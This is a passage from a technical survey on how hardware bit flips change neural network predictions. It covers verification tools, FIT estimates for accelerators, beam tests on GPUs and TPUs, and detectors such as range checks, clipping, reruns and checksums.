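More than 99% of the parameters were safe, yet for 69 of the 120 pictures at least one bit flip changed the predicted class. An attacker who can choose the bit needs only one such flip. The share of safe parameters matters more for random hardware errors, which will seldom hit an unsafe parameter.

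The network with five layers of 50 neurons failed on every picture, so size alone doesn't explain which networks were safe. In two larger networks, with three and five layers of 100 neurons, no single flip changed the class of any picture tested. However, Zhang and colleagues converted the weights of these two to integers after training, whereas they had trained the smaller networks with integer weights in mind.

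The proofs become harder when the pictures can vary. For the two larger networks with 4-bit weights, BFAVerifier settled all 40 cases with fixed pictures and one flipped bit. When each pixel could vary by the largest amount tested, eight of the 40 ran past the one-hour limit. This is a serious problem for a car, because its camera will rarely take exactly the same picture twice.

Zhang and colleagues also tested small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, checking safety rules over wide ranges of flight conditions. Of 165 cases, BFAVerifier proved 14 safe, found a bit flip that broke the rule in 133, and ran out of time on the other 18. The parameters it could not prove safe were most common in the early layers of these networks, rather than in the middle layers as in the digit classifiers.

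A completed proof from BFAVerifier is a much stronger guarantee than DeepVigor's statistics, but it covers only the chosen region of inputs and one corrupted stored weight or bias at a time. A wrong product from a multiplier or a flipped bit in an activation would need a separate proof. Zhang and colleagues leave floating-point weights for future work. They argue that attackers can almost always find a damaging flip in networks with such weights, so demonstrating attacks is more useful than trying to prove that none exist.

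## How often hardware errors change the class: the measurements

A car maker may want to know how often hardware errors will make its cars misread a picture. The share of bit flips that change the class is only part of the answer, because the result also depends on how often bits flip. Published figures can describe any of three quantities:

- The fault rate is the number of faults per hour in a piece of hardware.
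- The class-change probability is the chance that one of these faults changes the predicted class.
- The failure rate is the number of changed classes per hour, which is the product of the other two.

A network with a high class-change probability can still fail rarely if it uses little memory.

### From flipped bits to failures per billion hours

A component's failure rate in FIT is its raw fault rate per megabit times its size in megabits times the class-change probability. Li and colleagues applied this to a projected 16-nanometre version of the research chip Eyeriss. Its main buffer would hold 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits. At 20.49 FIT per megabit, about 125.5 of its bits would flip every billion hours. With ConvNet, 69.70% of the flips injected into the buffer changed the class, which gives 87 FIT. With AlexNet, only 0.16% did, which gives 0.20 FIT. The buffer and its fault rate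 are the same in both cases, so the more than 400-fold difference is due to the network alone.

The other buffers sit inside the processing engines. Each cell below gives the class-change probability and then the failure rate in FIT, for a 16-bit fixed-point format that reaches from −32 to 32:

| Buffer | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main buffer | 69.70% / 87.47 | 0.16% / 0.20 | 0.07% / 0.09 | 0.03% / 0.04 |
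| Weight memories | 66.37% / 62.74 | 3.17% / 3.00 | 2.87% / 2.71 | 4.13% / 3.90 |
| Image registers | 70.90% / 3.57 | 0.00% / 0.00 | 0.00% / 0.00 | 0.00% / 0.00 |
| Partial-sum registers | 27.98% / 2.82 | 0.06% / 0.006 | 0.17% / 0.02 | 0.00% / 0.00 |
| Total FIT | 156.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

Li and colleagues compare these rates with the limit of 10 FIT for the entire chip in a self-driving car. ConvNet's rate is about 16 times that limit. The other networks' rates are only about a third of it, but the limit also has to cover failures in the rest of the chip.

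For a single car processing 30 pictures a second, even 87 FIT means only about one changed class in 1.2 trillion pictures. But in a fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, an error would change a class about every 11 days.

These totals could be too low or too high. The published rates match a weight memory of 3.52 kilobits per processing engine, but the paper's list of sizes gives 3.52 kilobytes. If the list is right, the rate for the weight memories would be eight times the published one, and AlexNet's 3 FIT would become 24, which is over the limit. The totals could be too high because the formula multiplies the class-change probability by the size of the whole buffer, but that probability covers only faults that reach a value the program uses. The true rate is lower if any part of the buffer is empty or holds values the network has finished with.

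### Small networks and reused values

Li and colleagues attribute ConvNet's high rates to its few layers and classes and its lack of normalisation, but 69.70% is still remarkably high. If high bits do the most harm, flips in about 11 of the 16 bits change the class, and the eleventh bit from the top is worth only 1/32. Either ConvNet chose most of its classes by very small margins, or each buffered error spread widely enough to make up for its small size. I don't expect every small network to be this fragile.

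How often the chip reuses a stored value explains the differences between buffers better than it explains ConvNet's results. In AlexNet, a bit flip in a weight memory was about 50 times as likely to change the class as one in a partial-sum register. The chip applies a stored weight at many positions in the image, while a wrong partial sum affects only the next addition. A wrong value in an image register affects a single row of a feature map.

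Buffers also hold far more bits than the latches in the arithmetic path. In NiN, the weight memories had a failure rate of 3.90 FIT, compared with 0.004 FIT for the whole arithmetic path. Protecting the multipliers but not these memories would therefore barely reduce NiN's failure rate.

### The chance that one error changes the class

In their 2025 update, Li and colleagues compiled class-change probabilities from their own work and later injection studies. The figures for classifiers are:

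| Network | Pictures | Number format | Place of the error | Class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | ImageNet | float32 | Latches and buffers | 1.62% |
| NiN | ImageNet | float16 | Latches and buffers | 0.28% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | float32 | Latches and buffers | 0.38% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | float16 | Latches and buffers | 0.32% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | Activation | 0.80% |
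| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 32-bit fixed point | Activation | 0.32% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | Activation | 0.70% |
| SqueezeNet | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | Activation | 0.35% |
| GoogleNet | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | Activation | 0.30% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | Activation | 0.25% |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | Activation | 0.15% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 32-bit fixed point | Activation | 1.04% |
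| VGG11 | Traffic signs | 32-bit fixed point | Activation | 0.10% |

These rates all lie between 0.1% and about 1.6%, and Li and colleagues conclude that such networks are naturally very resilient. The list doesn't include ConvNet, which would have made the range much wider.

The rows are hard to compare. For AlexNet, the float32 figure comes from flips in simulated latches and buffers, while the 8-bit figure comes from flips in finished activations. This difference may explain why AlexNet looks more fragile in 8-bit integers than in float32, even though a flip in an 8-bit integer causes a much smaller error at worst. The safest comparison is between the six ImageNet networks with errors in 8-bit activations, where the deep ResNet50 and VGG19 did better than AlexNet and the compact ShuffleNet.

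The measured rate also depends on how researchers choose the bits to test. BinFI rated 9.10% of bits in VGG16 and 18.04% in VGG11 as dangerous, compared with 1.04% and 0.10% in this list. In VGG16, it tested only 100 values from each operation, so a small layer near the output counted as much as a huge early one. In a random sample of all activations, the huge layer would count for far more.

A larger network can fail often even when each error is unlikely to cause a failure, because it usually uses more hardware for longer, so more errors occur. In beam tests, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that the classifier ResNet and the object detector Faster R-CNN produced more than ten times as many silent corruptions per hour as YOLO, a simpler object detector. They conclude that the larger networks' higher accuracy doesn't make up for the extra errors.

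### Meta's parameter vulnerability factor

Engineers deciding which stored weights to protect need a separate probability for each part of a model. Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *PVF*, proposed such a measure at Meta, based on the architectural vulnerability factor for processors. The parameter vulnerability factor (PVF) is the probability that corrupting a given parameter, or group of parameters, makes the model's output wrong. To measure it, they load a trained model, flip a random bit in the chosen group, run the model on a test input and repeat this N times. If D runs turn a correct answer into a wrong one, then

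PVF = D / N

This is a narrower count than the number of changed classes, because it leaves out inputs that the model already got wrong.

Their main example is a recommendation model that predicts whether a user will click on an item. It looks up properties of the user and the item in large embedding tables, and a small stack of layers called the top MLP then computes the prediction. One flipped bit in the top MLP made the output wrong 0.4% of the time. For most of the embedding tables, the rate was below 0.0001%. Each rate was measured over a million injections. The embedding tables' rates are lower because each prediction reads only a few rows of a table and usually doesn't read the corrupted one.

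Jiao and colleagues write that at a rate of 0.4%, four in every 1,000 inferences will be incorrect. This is true only if every inference has a flipped bit, so 0.4% is the probability that a flipped bit makes an inference incorrect, not the overall failure rate.

Each experiment puts one flip into the chosen group regardless of its size, so the PVF shows where failures come from only when combined with group size. The largest embedding table has 162 million parameters, about 500 times as many as the top MLP, so it will receive about 500 times as many random flips. With a PVF of 0.0001%, it would still produce only about an eighth as many wrong outputs as the top MLP. Protecting the top MLP would therefore prevent more failures, and it has far fewer parameters to protect. Meta used the PVF this way when designing its AI chip, MTIA.

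### Why beam tests give much higher percentages

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues report that up to 61% of errors were critical, which seems to contradict injection results of around 1%. Much of the gap comes from using different denominators. In an injection experiment, researchers know how many faults they caused and divide by that number. In a beam test, they can't detect faults that leave the output unchanged, so they divide by the number of corrupted outputs.

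Suppose 10,000 bits flip. Of these errors, 9,000 leave the network's output unchanged, 980 change the output but not the class, and 20 change the class. An injection study would report that 0.2% of errors change the class (20 in 10,000), while a beam test of the same chip would report 2% (20 in 1,000) because it counts only the errors that change the output.

The beam results also vary widely among themselves:

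| Network | Hardware | Critical share of corrupted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | Tesla K40, ECC off | 8% |
| YOLOv1 | Tesla K40, ECC on | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | Tesla K40, ECC off | 5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Tesla K40, ECC on | 25% |
| YOLOv3, float16 | Tesla V100, ECC on | 21% |
| YOLOv3, float32 | Tesla V100, ECC on | 27% |
| ResNet-50 | FPGA accelerator | 1.6% |

The last row comes from a neutron test by Agiakatsikas and colleagues, as reported in Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*. Of 5,985 runs, 2,964 gave correct outputs, 89 crashed, 2,886 had tolerable errors and 46 had critical ones. Critical errors occurred in 1.6% of the runs with corrupted outputs and 0.8% of all runs. Nearly half the runs had corrupted outputs, so some of those runs may have contained more than one hardware error.

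ResNet-50 is also the only classifier in the table. The others detect objects, and for them an error counts as critical if it causes even one missed or false detection in a picture.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute YOLOv1's 61% critical share to ECC removing mostly harmless errors in memory and leaving the more damaging ones that start in unprotected circuits. That would raise the share, but not by this much. YOLOv1 had 21% fewer silent corruptions with ECC on, so even if all the removed ones had been tolerable, the critical share would have gone from 8% to only about 10%. A share of 61% means that critical errors became about six times as frequent with ECC on, and the same calculation gives a fourfold rise for Faster R-CNN. Correcting memory errors shouldn't cause that, so small counts or some other difference between the test runs may be responsible.

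The paper gives failure rates only relative to one another, to protect business-sensitive information, so readers cannot compare them with the limit of 10 FIT.

### Errors that corrupt many values at once

Beam tests have also shown that the usual injected fault, a single flipped bit, is often too mild. Most of the work in these networks is matrix multiplication. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran matrix multiplication alone in the beam, most corrupted results had more than one wrong element, often in a line or a rectangle. Rectangles appear when a fault disturbs the scheduling of many threads, and ECC doesn't prevent them. When the researchers flipped single bits in the same program, they got exactly one wrong element every time.

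They then injected four kinds of fault into YOLOv3, with 2,000 injections of each kind for each number format. They flipped one bit, replaced the result of one instruction with a random value, replaced the results in all 32 threads of a warp with random values, or set the results in a whole warp to zero. Random values in a whole warp were much more harmful than zeros and had the highest critical rates, 45.7% in float16 and 50.1% in float32.

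The 8.66-fold underestimate comes from this experiment. In float32, the critical rate for the mixture of all four faults was 8.66 times the rate for single flips. In float16, the ratio was 3.53. The neutron beam served as a check on the mixture, whose critical rates were close to those measured in the beam.

This agreement is encouraging, but the mixture may still be unrealistic. The researchers did not measure how often each kind of fault occurs in a real GPU. They also injected faults only while the network processed pictures that had produced critical errors in the beam, and those pictures are probably more fragile than average. It seems safe to conclude that single flips are too mild to represent GPU faults, but the factor of 8.66 applies to one object detector in one number format.

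### Beam tests of Google's TPUs

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do their arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass values directly to their neighbours. The Coral Edge TPU is a small version that works in 8-bit integers. Rech and Rech (2022), in *Reliability of Google's Tensor Processing Units for Embedded Applications*, exposed it to as many neutrons as it would naturally receive in more than 30 million years. Errors were frequent, but most altered the results only slightly and didn't change what eight convolutional networks detected or classified.

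Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to six image-classifying transformers in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*. The chips spent 266 hours in the beam, equivalent to about 258 billion hours, or 29 million years, of natural exposure (the paper gives this as 258 billion years). Critical errors were again rare, and when the class did change, the expected class was still among the top five. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that on ImageNet the new class usually came from outside the original top five. The chips' 8-bit integers rule out the enormous errors that scramble a whole ranking, which may explain the difference.

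To find where the harmful errors start, Coelho and colleagues ran parts of two of the transformers separately in the beam, recorded the corrupted outputs, and fed them into the complete networks. The transformer layers suffered the most corruptions, but few of these changed the class. Corruptions in the patch embedding, the step that turns patches of the picture into vectors, were rarer but changed the class in about 15% of cases in the smaller network and 20% in the larger one. This step takes very little arithmetic, so running it twice would add almost no computation.

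Within each part of the network, the initial errors that later changed the class were about as large as those that didn't, so size was a poor predictor of the outcome. Large errors are the most likely to change the class in number formats that cover a wider range of values than the network needs, but this seems to be much less true on an 8-bit chip.

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) exposed TPUs to neutrons, protons and heavy ions for the equivalent of 104 million years on Earth and more than 1,000 years in space. On TPUs too, single flipped bits described the damage poorly, because faults typically corrupted a rectangular region of a layer's output. The group built these patterns into a software injector called TPU-FI. In *Reliability analysis of deep learning accelerators via software-level fault injection*, Sadati Seyedmahaleh (2025) explains that the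 aim is to get realistic faults from a few expensive hardware tests and then inject them cheaply in software.

TPU-FI's predicted failure rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average. Because the tool was also tuned with beam data, a test on a chip not used for tuning would be more convincing. In six million injections, convolutional and fully connected layers were the most vulnerable. Errors also spread along different paths for different inputs, especially in networks with attention. *The Anatomy of a Misprediction* (Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues, 2026) adds circuit simulations to beam tests and software injection to trace wrong predictions back to the part of the chip where they began.

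Google has also tested one of its large data-centre chips, the Trillium TPU. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues propose putting such chips on satellites and report exposing one to a beam of 67 MeV protons. While the chip ran a transformer, they saw one silent corruption for every 14.4 to 20 rad of radiation, depending on the task. They expect a shielded satellite to receive about 150 rad a year, so at 17 rad per event, each chip would have about nine silent corruptions a year.

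They also express this as roughly one per three million inferences, assuming one inference per second. At 100 inferences a second, the figure would be one per 300 million, but the chip would still have nine corruptions a year. A cluster of 1,000 chips would have about 24 a day. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider the rate probably acceptable for inference and leave open whether it is acceptable for training. They counted silent corruptions without checking how many changed a prediction, so their figure is an upper limit on how often errors from this cause change the prediction.

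Silent corruptions were far more common than crashes on this chip, which crashed about once per 5,000 rad. On the GPUs that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested, crashes and other detected failures were more common than silent corruptions.

### Thirty-nine birds in a row

A proton test from September 2026 shows that counting wrong outputs one by one can be misleading. Memon and colleagues used Tensil, an open-source accelerator, on an FPGA board running Linux. The board's main memory had no ECC, and they added no other protection. The network, ResNet-20, classified ten CIFAR-10 pictures in random order, in blocks of 100 inferences. Before and after each block, the software reloaded the accelerator's configuration.

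In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. Answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and the system log showed nothing unusual. Only the comparison with the known classes revealed the error. The wrong answers continued until the block ended and might have gone on much longer in a longer block. The next block failed to complete, and it is unclear whether the reload had cleared the fault.

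Another block had three wrong answers. Over the whole test, 42 of the 6,200 recorded answers were wrong, or 0.7%. Memon and colleagues count a run of wrong answers from one corrupted state as a single event, so the 42 wrong answers amount to two class-changing events. The test also had seven interruptions that required at least a restart of the program.

The number of events measures how often something goes wrong, and the number of wrong answers measures how much harm it does before someone notices. Most injection studies corrupt a value for only a single inference, so they don't measure that harm.

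The true number of events may be higher, because Memon and colleagues kept the predicted classes for only 62 of the 92 blocks they started. In the run with the birds, the eight completed blocks without these records were the same eight in which the on-chip memory had reported corrected errors.

### How sure the counts are

Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If events occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of two is compatible with a true average of about 0.24 to 7.2 (95% limits, like the others below). Memon and colleagues therefore give a range for the rate of class-changing events whose upper end is about 30 times its lower end.

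A count of zero also contains information. If the expected number of events is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. After N injections without a single class change, the probability could therefore still be as high as

3 / N

Both class-changing events in the proton test occurred with a wide beam that also covered the memory chip and other parts of the board. None occurred with a narrower beam aimed mainly at the processor. The two results are still compatible with equal rates, because the upper limit calculated from zero events with the narrow beam is slightly above the rate measured with the wide one. They therefore don't rule out the processor as the source of the errors.

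The same reasoning applies to injection. With 3,000 injections per buffer, the 0.16% for AlexNet's main buffer is about five class changes, and the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.49 FIT. NiN's 0.03% is a single class change. Where the table has 0.00%, the true probability could be up to 0.1%. ConvNet's 69.70% is accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points because it is based on about 2,000 class changes.

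For rare events, the relative uncertainty in the measured rate is about 2/√k, where k is the number of events observed. Coelho and colleagues collected at least 100 events for each of their small test programs on the Coral TPU, so the uncertainty is at most about 20%. Measuring ResNet50's 0.25% rate of class changes to within 10% would require 400 class changes, and therefore about 160,000 injections.

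Meta's figure of less than 0.0001% means that none of a million injections made the output wrong, so the upper limit is actually 0.0003%. Jiao and colleagues also flipped 128 bits at once in the embedding tables, and the figure stayed below 0.0001%, so the probability for a single flip is probably far lower.

These formulas apply only if the injections are independent and representative. A thousand injections into one picture show how fragile that picture is, but provide little information about other pictures. More injections also don't correct for an unrealistic fault. If single flips understate the harm 8.66-fold, injecting a million of them will narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate 8.66 times too low.

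## Detectors that look only for class-changing errors

The simplest way to detect a hardware error is to run the network twice and compare the results, which roughly doubles the computation. Methods that need less computation look for patterns that injection experiments have found in harmful errors. For example, many of these errors produce enormous values or affect pictures that the network classifies by a narrow margin. Each method misses the class-changing errors that don't fit its pattern.

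### Running the network twice

Duplication flags different errors depending on where the program compares the two runs. If it compares only the predicted classes, it flags only class-changing errors, but it has to finish both runs first. If it compares the activations after each layer, it can stop at the first mismatch and repeat only that layer, but it also flags errors that later layers would have erased. Li and colleagues raise this objection, citing AlexNet, where pooling and ReLU masked more than four in five faults.

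When two results differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. A third run can settle this by majority vote, but it brings the total to three times the original work. Duplication also misses errors that affect both runs equally, such as a flipped bit in a stored weight that both read.

Some manufacturers accept the expense of fully redundant computation, and Mahmoud and colleagues give Tesla's self-driving chip as an example. Other systems may not have time for it. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) considers a car that has to process a camera frame every 33 milliseconds. The object detector YOLOv5 needs 25.5 milliseconds per frame, so protection can add less than 30% to that time. A second run on the same chip would bring the total to 51 milliseconds. A second chip could run in parallel, but it would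 add to the car's price and power consumption.

### Range checks

In wide number formats, most class-changing errors produce values that the network never reaches without a fault. Li and colleagues built a detector that looks for such values. Before deployment, they run the network without faults on representative images and record the lowest and highest activation in each layer. They then widen each range by 10% to allow for unfamiliar images. Activations in AlexNet's first layer run from −692 to 663, so the limits become −761 and 729. The last layer's limits are −6.1 and 17.4. In use, the host processor checks each layer's activations in a buffer while the accelerator computes the next layer.

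Li and colleagues tested the detector with 180,000 bit flips in AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, using three floating-point formats and the wide fixed-point format. It caught 92.5% of the class-changing errors on average. They calculate that it would cut the failure rate of the projected Eyeriss chip from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT in float32, but only from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT in float16. The weaker float16 result is plausible because a fifth of the harmful float16 values in AlexNet lay within the normal range. The test left out ConvNet and the narrow fixed-point formats, where errors seldom produce values that stand out as clearly.

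### How many alarms are false

Li and colleagues also report a precision of 90.21%. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are true, but they define it as

1 − (benign errors that raise an alarm / all injected faults)

The figure therefore means that 9.79% of all injected faults raised a false alarm. (Li and colleagues repeat the figure in their 2025 update but leave out the "1 −".) Suppose 10 of 1,000 injected faults change the class. The detector catches about 9 of them and flags about 98 benign errors, so only about 9% of its alarms are for class-changing errors. If 100 of the 1,000 faults changed the class, the share would be about 49%.

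In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Geissler, Qutub and colleagues measured precision in the usual sense and found much higher values. They flipped single bits in float32 versions of ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, and separately counted runs that produced infinity or NaN. For errors in activations, precision ranged from 82% in VGG-16 to 98% in ResNet-50, and the range checks caught at least 99.4% of the class-changing errors. For errors in weights, precision was above 99%.

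Normalisation may explain part of the difference. The AlexNet and CaffeNet versions that Li and colleagues used have normalisation layers that shrink huge values after each of the first two layers, so a check placed before normalisation flags errors that normalisation would then make harmless. Li and colleagues recommend placing the checks after the normalisation layers. The AlexNet version that Geissler and colleagues tested has no normalisation layers.

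All these figures come from runs with an injected fault, but almost every run in normal use is fault-free, and a range check can raise alarms on those runs too. Chen and colleagues found that 5 of 50,000 new pictures produced values in a fault-free VGG16 outside the limits learned from its training pictures. At 30 pictures a second, that is about 11 alarms an hour. If the network had AlexNet's failure rate of 3.2 FIT on Eyeriss, there would be more than 3 billion of these alarms for every class-changing error. Alarms on benign errors would be negligible by comparison, because hardware errors are so rare. Geissler and colleagues saw no alarms in their fault-free tests, but with about 1,000 ImageNet pictures the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

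How much these alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. Running one picture in 10,000 a second time adds almost no computation, but a car that stopped at every alarm would stop 11 times an hour and be useless.

### Clipping instead of raising an alarm

Ranger, a method by Chen and colleagues, replaces any value beyond a layer's limit with the limit itself and lets the inference continue without raising an alarm. The limits are the highest and lowest activations seen on about 20% of the training pictures.

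Ranger has to clip the outputs of max-pooling layers as well as those of ReLU layers. Suppose that, without faults, one ReLU layer's outputs never exceed 10 and the next one's never exceed 1,000, with a max-pooling layer and a convolution between them. A fault changes a pooled value from 2 to 1,026. If Ranger clipped only the ReLU outputs, the error would spread through the convolution and could leave many values at 1,000. Max-pooling cannot produce a value larger than its inputs, so Ranger applies the limit of 10 to its output too, and the convolution receives 10 instead of 1,026.

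In tests on six classifiers, with ten pictures each, Ranger reduced the share of injected faults that changed the class from 14.92% to 0.44%. It didn't lower the fault-free accuracy of any classifier. Clipping increased the number of arithmetic operations by an average of 0.53%, but the measured running time on GPUs rose by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. When Chen and colleagues flipped two to five bits in different values at once, Ranger reduced the share of faults that changed the class in two classifiers from 47.55% to 0.87%.

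The starting rate of 14.92% is much higher than in most injection studies, probably because the 32-bit fixed-point format allows very large errors. Clipping would have less to remove in a narrower format. The tests also exclude the last layer, where an error changes a logit directly and clipping doesn't help. Chen and colleagues suggest duplicating that layer, which holds only 0.0047% of the values in VGG16.

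Ranger is less effective against flipped bits in stored weights. Geissler and colleagues compared it with a variant that sets out-of-range values to zero. They flipped one sign or exponent bit in a weight and measured how often the class changed:

| Network | No protection | Clipped to the limit | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.7% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 11.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet | 10.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% |

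A wrong weight can corrupt a whole feature map. Clipping leaves the map full of the highest normal values, which act as strong evidence for some feature in later layers, while replacing the corrupted values with zeros removes the map's influence. For single wrong activations, both methods reduced class changes to 0.3% or less.

Chen and colleagues had rejected replacing out-of-range values with zeros because doing so made three of five VGG16 predictions wrong. Those five pictures may well have been the ones whose values exceeded the limits without a fault. If so, zeros spoil only three predictions in 50,000, a small harm compared with the much better protection they give against wrong weights.

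Both kinds of clipping hide the error. Unless the program also records that it clipped something, nobody learns that a stored weight is wrong, and the error stays in memory until the next reload.

### Why 8-bit integers defeat range checks

Quantisation sets the step size so that a network's normal activations fill the whole integer range. In the earlier 8-bit example, one flip turned 0.75 into 2.75, which is also a normal activation, so a range check would not flag it and Ranger would not clip it. If normal activations reach both ends of the range, adding a 10% margin puts the limits beyond any number the format can represent.

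Mahmoud and colleagues make this argument. Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work with 8-bit integers too, but didn't test it. The format already prevents enormous errors, which are much of what Ranger is meant to catch, and a range check would miss most of the class-changing errors that remain.

For narrow formats, Li and colleagues propose hardening only the latches that hold the high bits, because only errors in those bits are dangerous. One type of hardened latch takes twice the area of a normal one and fails 37 times less often. A triplicated latch takes 3.5 times the area and fails a million times less often. They estimate that for AlexNet in 16-bit fixed point, the best mix of latches would cut the latches' failure rate 100-fold and add about 25% to latch area. The buffers, which cause most of the failures on Eyeriss, would need separate protection.

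### Rerunning uncertain predictions

Mahmoud and colleagues developed a method that does work with 8-bit integers. If the gap between the two highest probabilities is below a threshold, the program classifies the picture again and compares the two results. For pictures with a gap below 0.01, an average of 11.9% of injected errors changed the class, compared with less than 1% for all pictures.

The developer chooses the threshold by weighing the share of class-changing errors caught against the number of pictures rerun. Catching 90% of these errors meant rerunning an average of 17% of pictures across seven networks, and 9% for ResNet50. A threshold on the highest probability alone required rerunning 31%. Nearly all of these reruns repeat a fault-free inference, so false alarms account for almost all of the method's extra computation.

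An average of 17% extra work can be misleading for a system with deadlines. A rerun doubles the time for that picture, so a car must have time for two runs in every frame, even if it seldom needs the second. Narrow gaps can also occur on many pictures in a row. Mahmoud and colleagues warn that on pictures unlike the training data, the gap may be narrow almost every time, and the extra work can approach 100%.

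Another weakness is that the program measures the gap in an output that may already be wrong. In the earlier example with an 8-bit activation, a flip gave truck a logit of 4.6 and car 4.4. Their probabilities differ by about 0.10, so a threshold of 0.2 would trigger a rerun and reveal the error. In float16, flipping the top exponent bit put truck's logit ahead by tens of thousands. Softmax turns that lead into a probability of practically 100%, so the program accepts the wrong answer without a rerun. Range checks easily catch errors of that size, so the two methods complement each other. Mahmoud and colleagues tested reruns only with 8-bit integers.

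### Duplicating the fragile feature maps

The same paper describes a way to duplicate only part of the network. Mahmoud and colleagues rank the feature maps with ΔLoss and add a second copy of each kernel that produces a fragile map. If the two copies of a map differ, an error has occurred in one of them. The next layer uses only one copy, so the duplication doesn't multiply from layer to layer.

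This comparison never raises an alarm on a fault-free run, though it does flag benign errors. It also misses errors in the layer's input, because both copies of the map are computed from the same wrong value. Catching 90% of the class-changing errors took 62% more multiply-and-accumulate operations on average across the networks, but only 29% more for SqueezeNet.

Duplication is more useful when combined with reruns. The developer sets a threshold for reruns, then duplicates the feature maps responsible for the class-changing errors that reruns would miss. Mahmoud and colleagues tuned this combination on 40,000 pictures and tested it on 10,000 others, with 10 million injections per network. The combination caught 99.78% of the class-changing errors for about 48% more work on average, and about 20% more for ResNet50. Each method alone needed close to 100% more work to reach similar coverage.

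The paper also reports that the combination increased running time by 1.6% on an Nvidia Jetson GPU. That measurement includes the duplicated feature maps but not the reruns, so it understates the total increase.

### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Checking the product of two matrices takes far less work than computing it again. The technique is called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT). Take two small matrices, with semicolons separating their rows:

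A = (1, 2; 3, 4)

B = (5, 6; 7, 8)

A × B = (19, 22; 43, 50)

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and the rows of B add up to 11 and 15. The sum of all four numbers in the product must equal 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, and it does. If an error turns the 22 into 30, the sum becomes 142, and the difference of 8 reveals the error. Similar sums for each row and column show that the first row and the second column are both 8 too high. The program can then subtract 8 from the number where they cross.

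*ApproxABFT* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of multiply-and-accumulate operations needed to check the product of two n × n matrices. Once the program has the row and column sums, detecting an error takes about n operations and locating it takes about 2n². The multiplication itself takes n³. For n = 1,000, these are a thousand, two million and a billion operations.

Actual running times depend on the hardware. On a GPU, some layers are limited by the speed of the arithmetic units and others by the time it takes to fetch data from memory. In the layers limited by memory, the arithmetic units can do extra checks while data is being fetched, which adds little running time. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) chooses each layer's checksum method based on which limit applies. This reduced the added running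 time by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3 compared with traditional ABFT.

A checksum can detect several errors unless they cancel. Correcting them is harder, because a wrong row sum and a wrong column sum identify the faulty element only if that row and column contain no other errors. In beam tests, real faults often corrupted whole lines or rectangles of a matrix product. Checksums also don't cover operations such as activation functions, and they miss a weight that was corrupted before the program computed the sums, because the sums still match.

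### Checksums that ignore small deviations

An ordinary checksum flags benign errors as readily as class-changing ones. Xue and colleagues therefore correct a matrix product only if its total deviation exceeds a threshold. In DeepViT-S, an image-classifying transformer, accuracy stayed close to its fault-free level as long as this deviation was below about 100. They set a separate threshold for each matrix multiplication, as high as the required accuracy allows. They also ignore small deviations in single rows and columns, so that fewer numbers need correcting, and set any numbers they cannot correct to zero.

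On four vision transformers, this reduced computing overhead by 25.92% to 81.62% compared with ordinary ABFT. It also raised accuracy under errors, mainly because ordinary ABFT left numbers unchanged when it could not correct them.

These savings depend on a high error rate. Accuracy in DeepViT-S began to fall at about one flipped bit in two billion. A network of this kind does billions of operations per picture, so at that rate most pictures involve several errors. Errors are so rare on a normal chip at sea level that the correction step would almost never run. Skipping it would save practically nothing, and the routine checks would still require as much computation.

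Chips that are deliberately run at low voltage do have high error rates. *ReaLM* applies the same idea to language models on such chips and corrects errors only as often as the model's tolerance for them requires. It improved energy efficiency by up to 35.83% over existing methods without making the models perform worse.

Xue and colleagues judge their thresholds by average accuracy, which doesn't guarantee any single prediction. A deviation of 99 may come from one wrong number that changes the predicted class when the top two scores are close, and their method would ignore it.

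### Errors that leave no visible trace

A range check tests each activation separately. Other detectors learn how a layer's activations normally look as a group. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe one of these, Dr. DNA, in their own proposal, *SAVE*. Dr. DNA uses the distribution of activations to detect and correct bit flips.

Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, describe a simpler detector from the Politecnico di Torino that adds up all the outputs of each convolutional layer. They find the layer with the largest average sum in fault-free runs and set a limit six standard deviations above that average. If any layer's sum exceeds this limit, the program stops the inference.

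The detector was tested on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 images. Each of the 4,160 experiments flipped one random bit in a float32 weight and left it flipped. The detector correctly stopped 2.15% of the faulty inferences, in which the class had changed, and stopped another 1.04% in which it had not, so about two-thirds of its alarms were true. In 0.03% of the inferences, the class changed but every sum looked normal. These missed cases make up about 1.4% of all the class changes.

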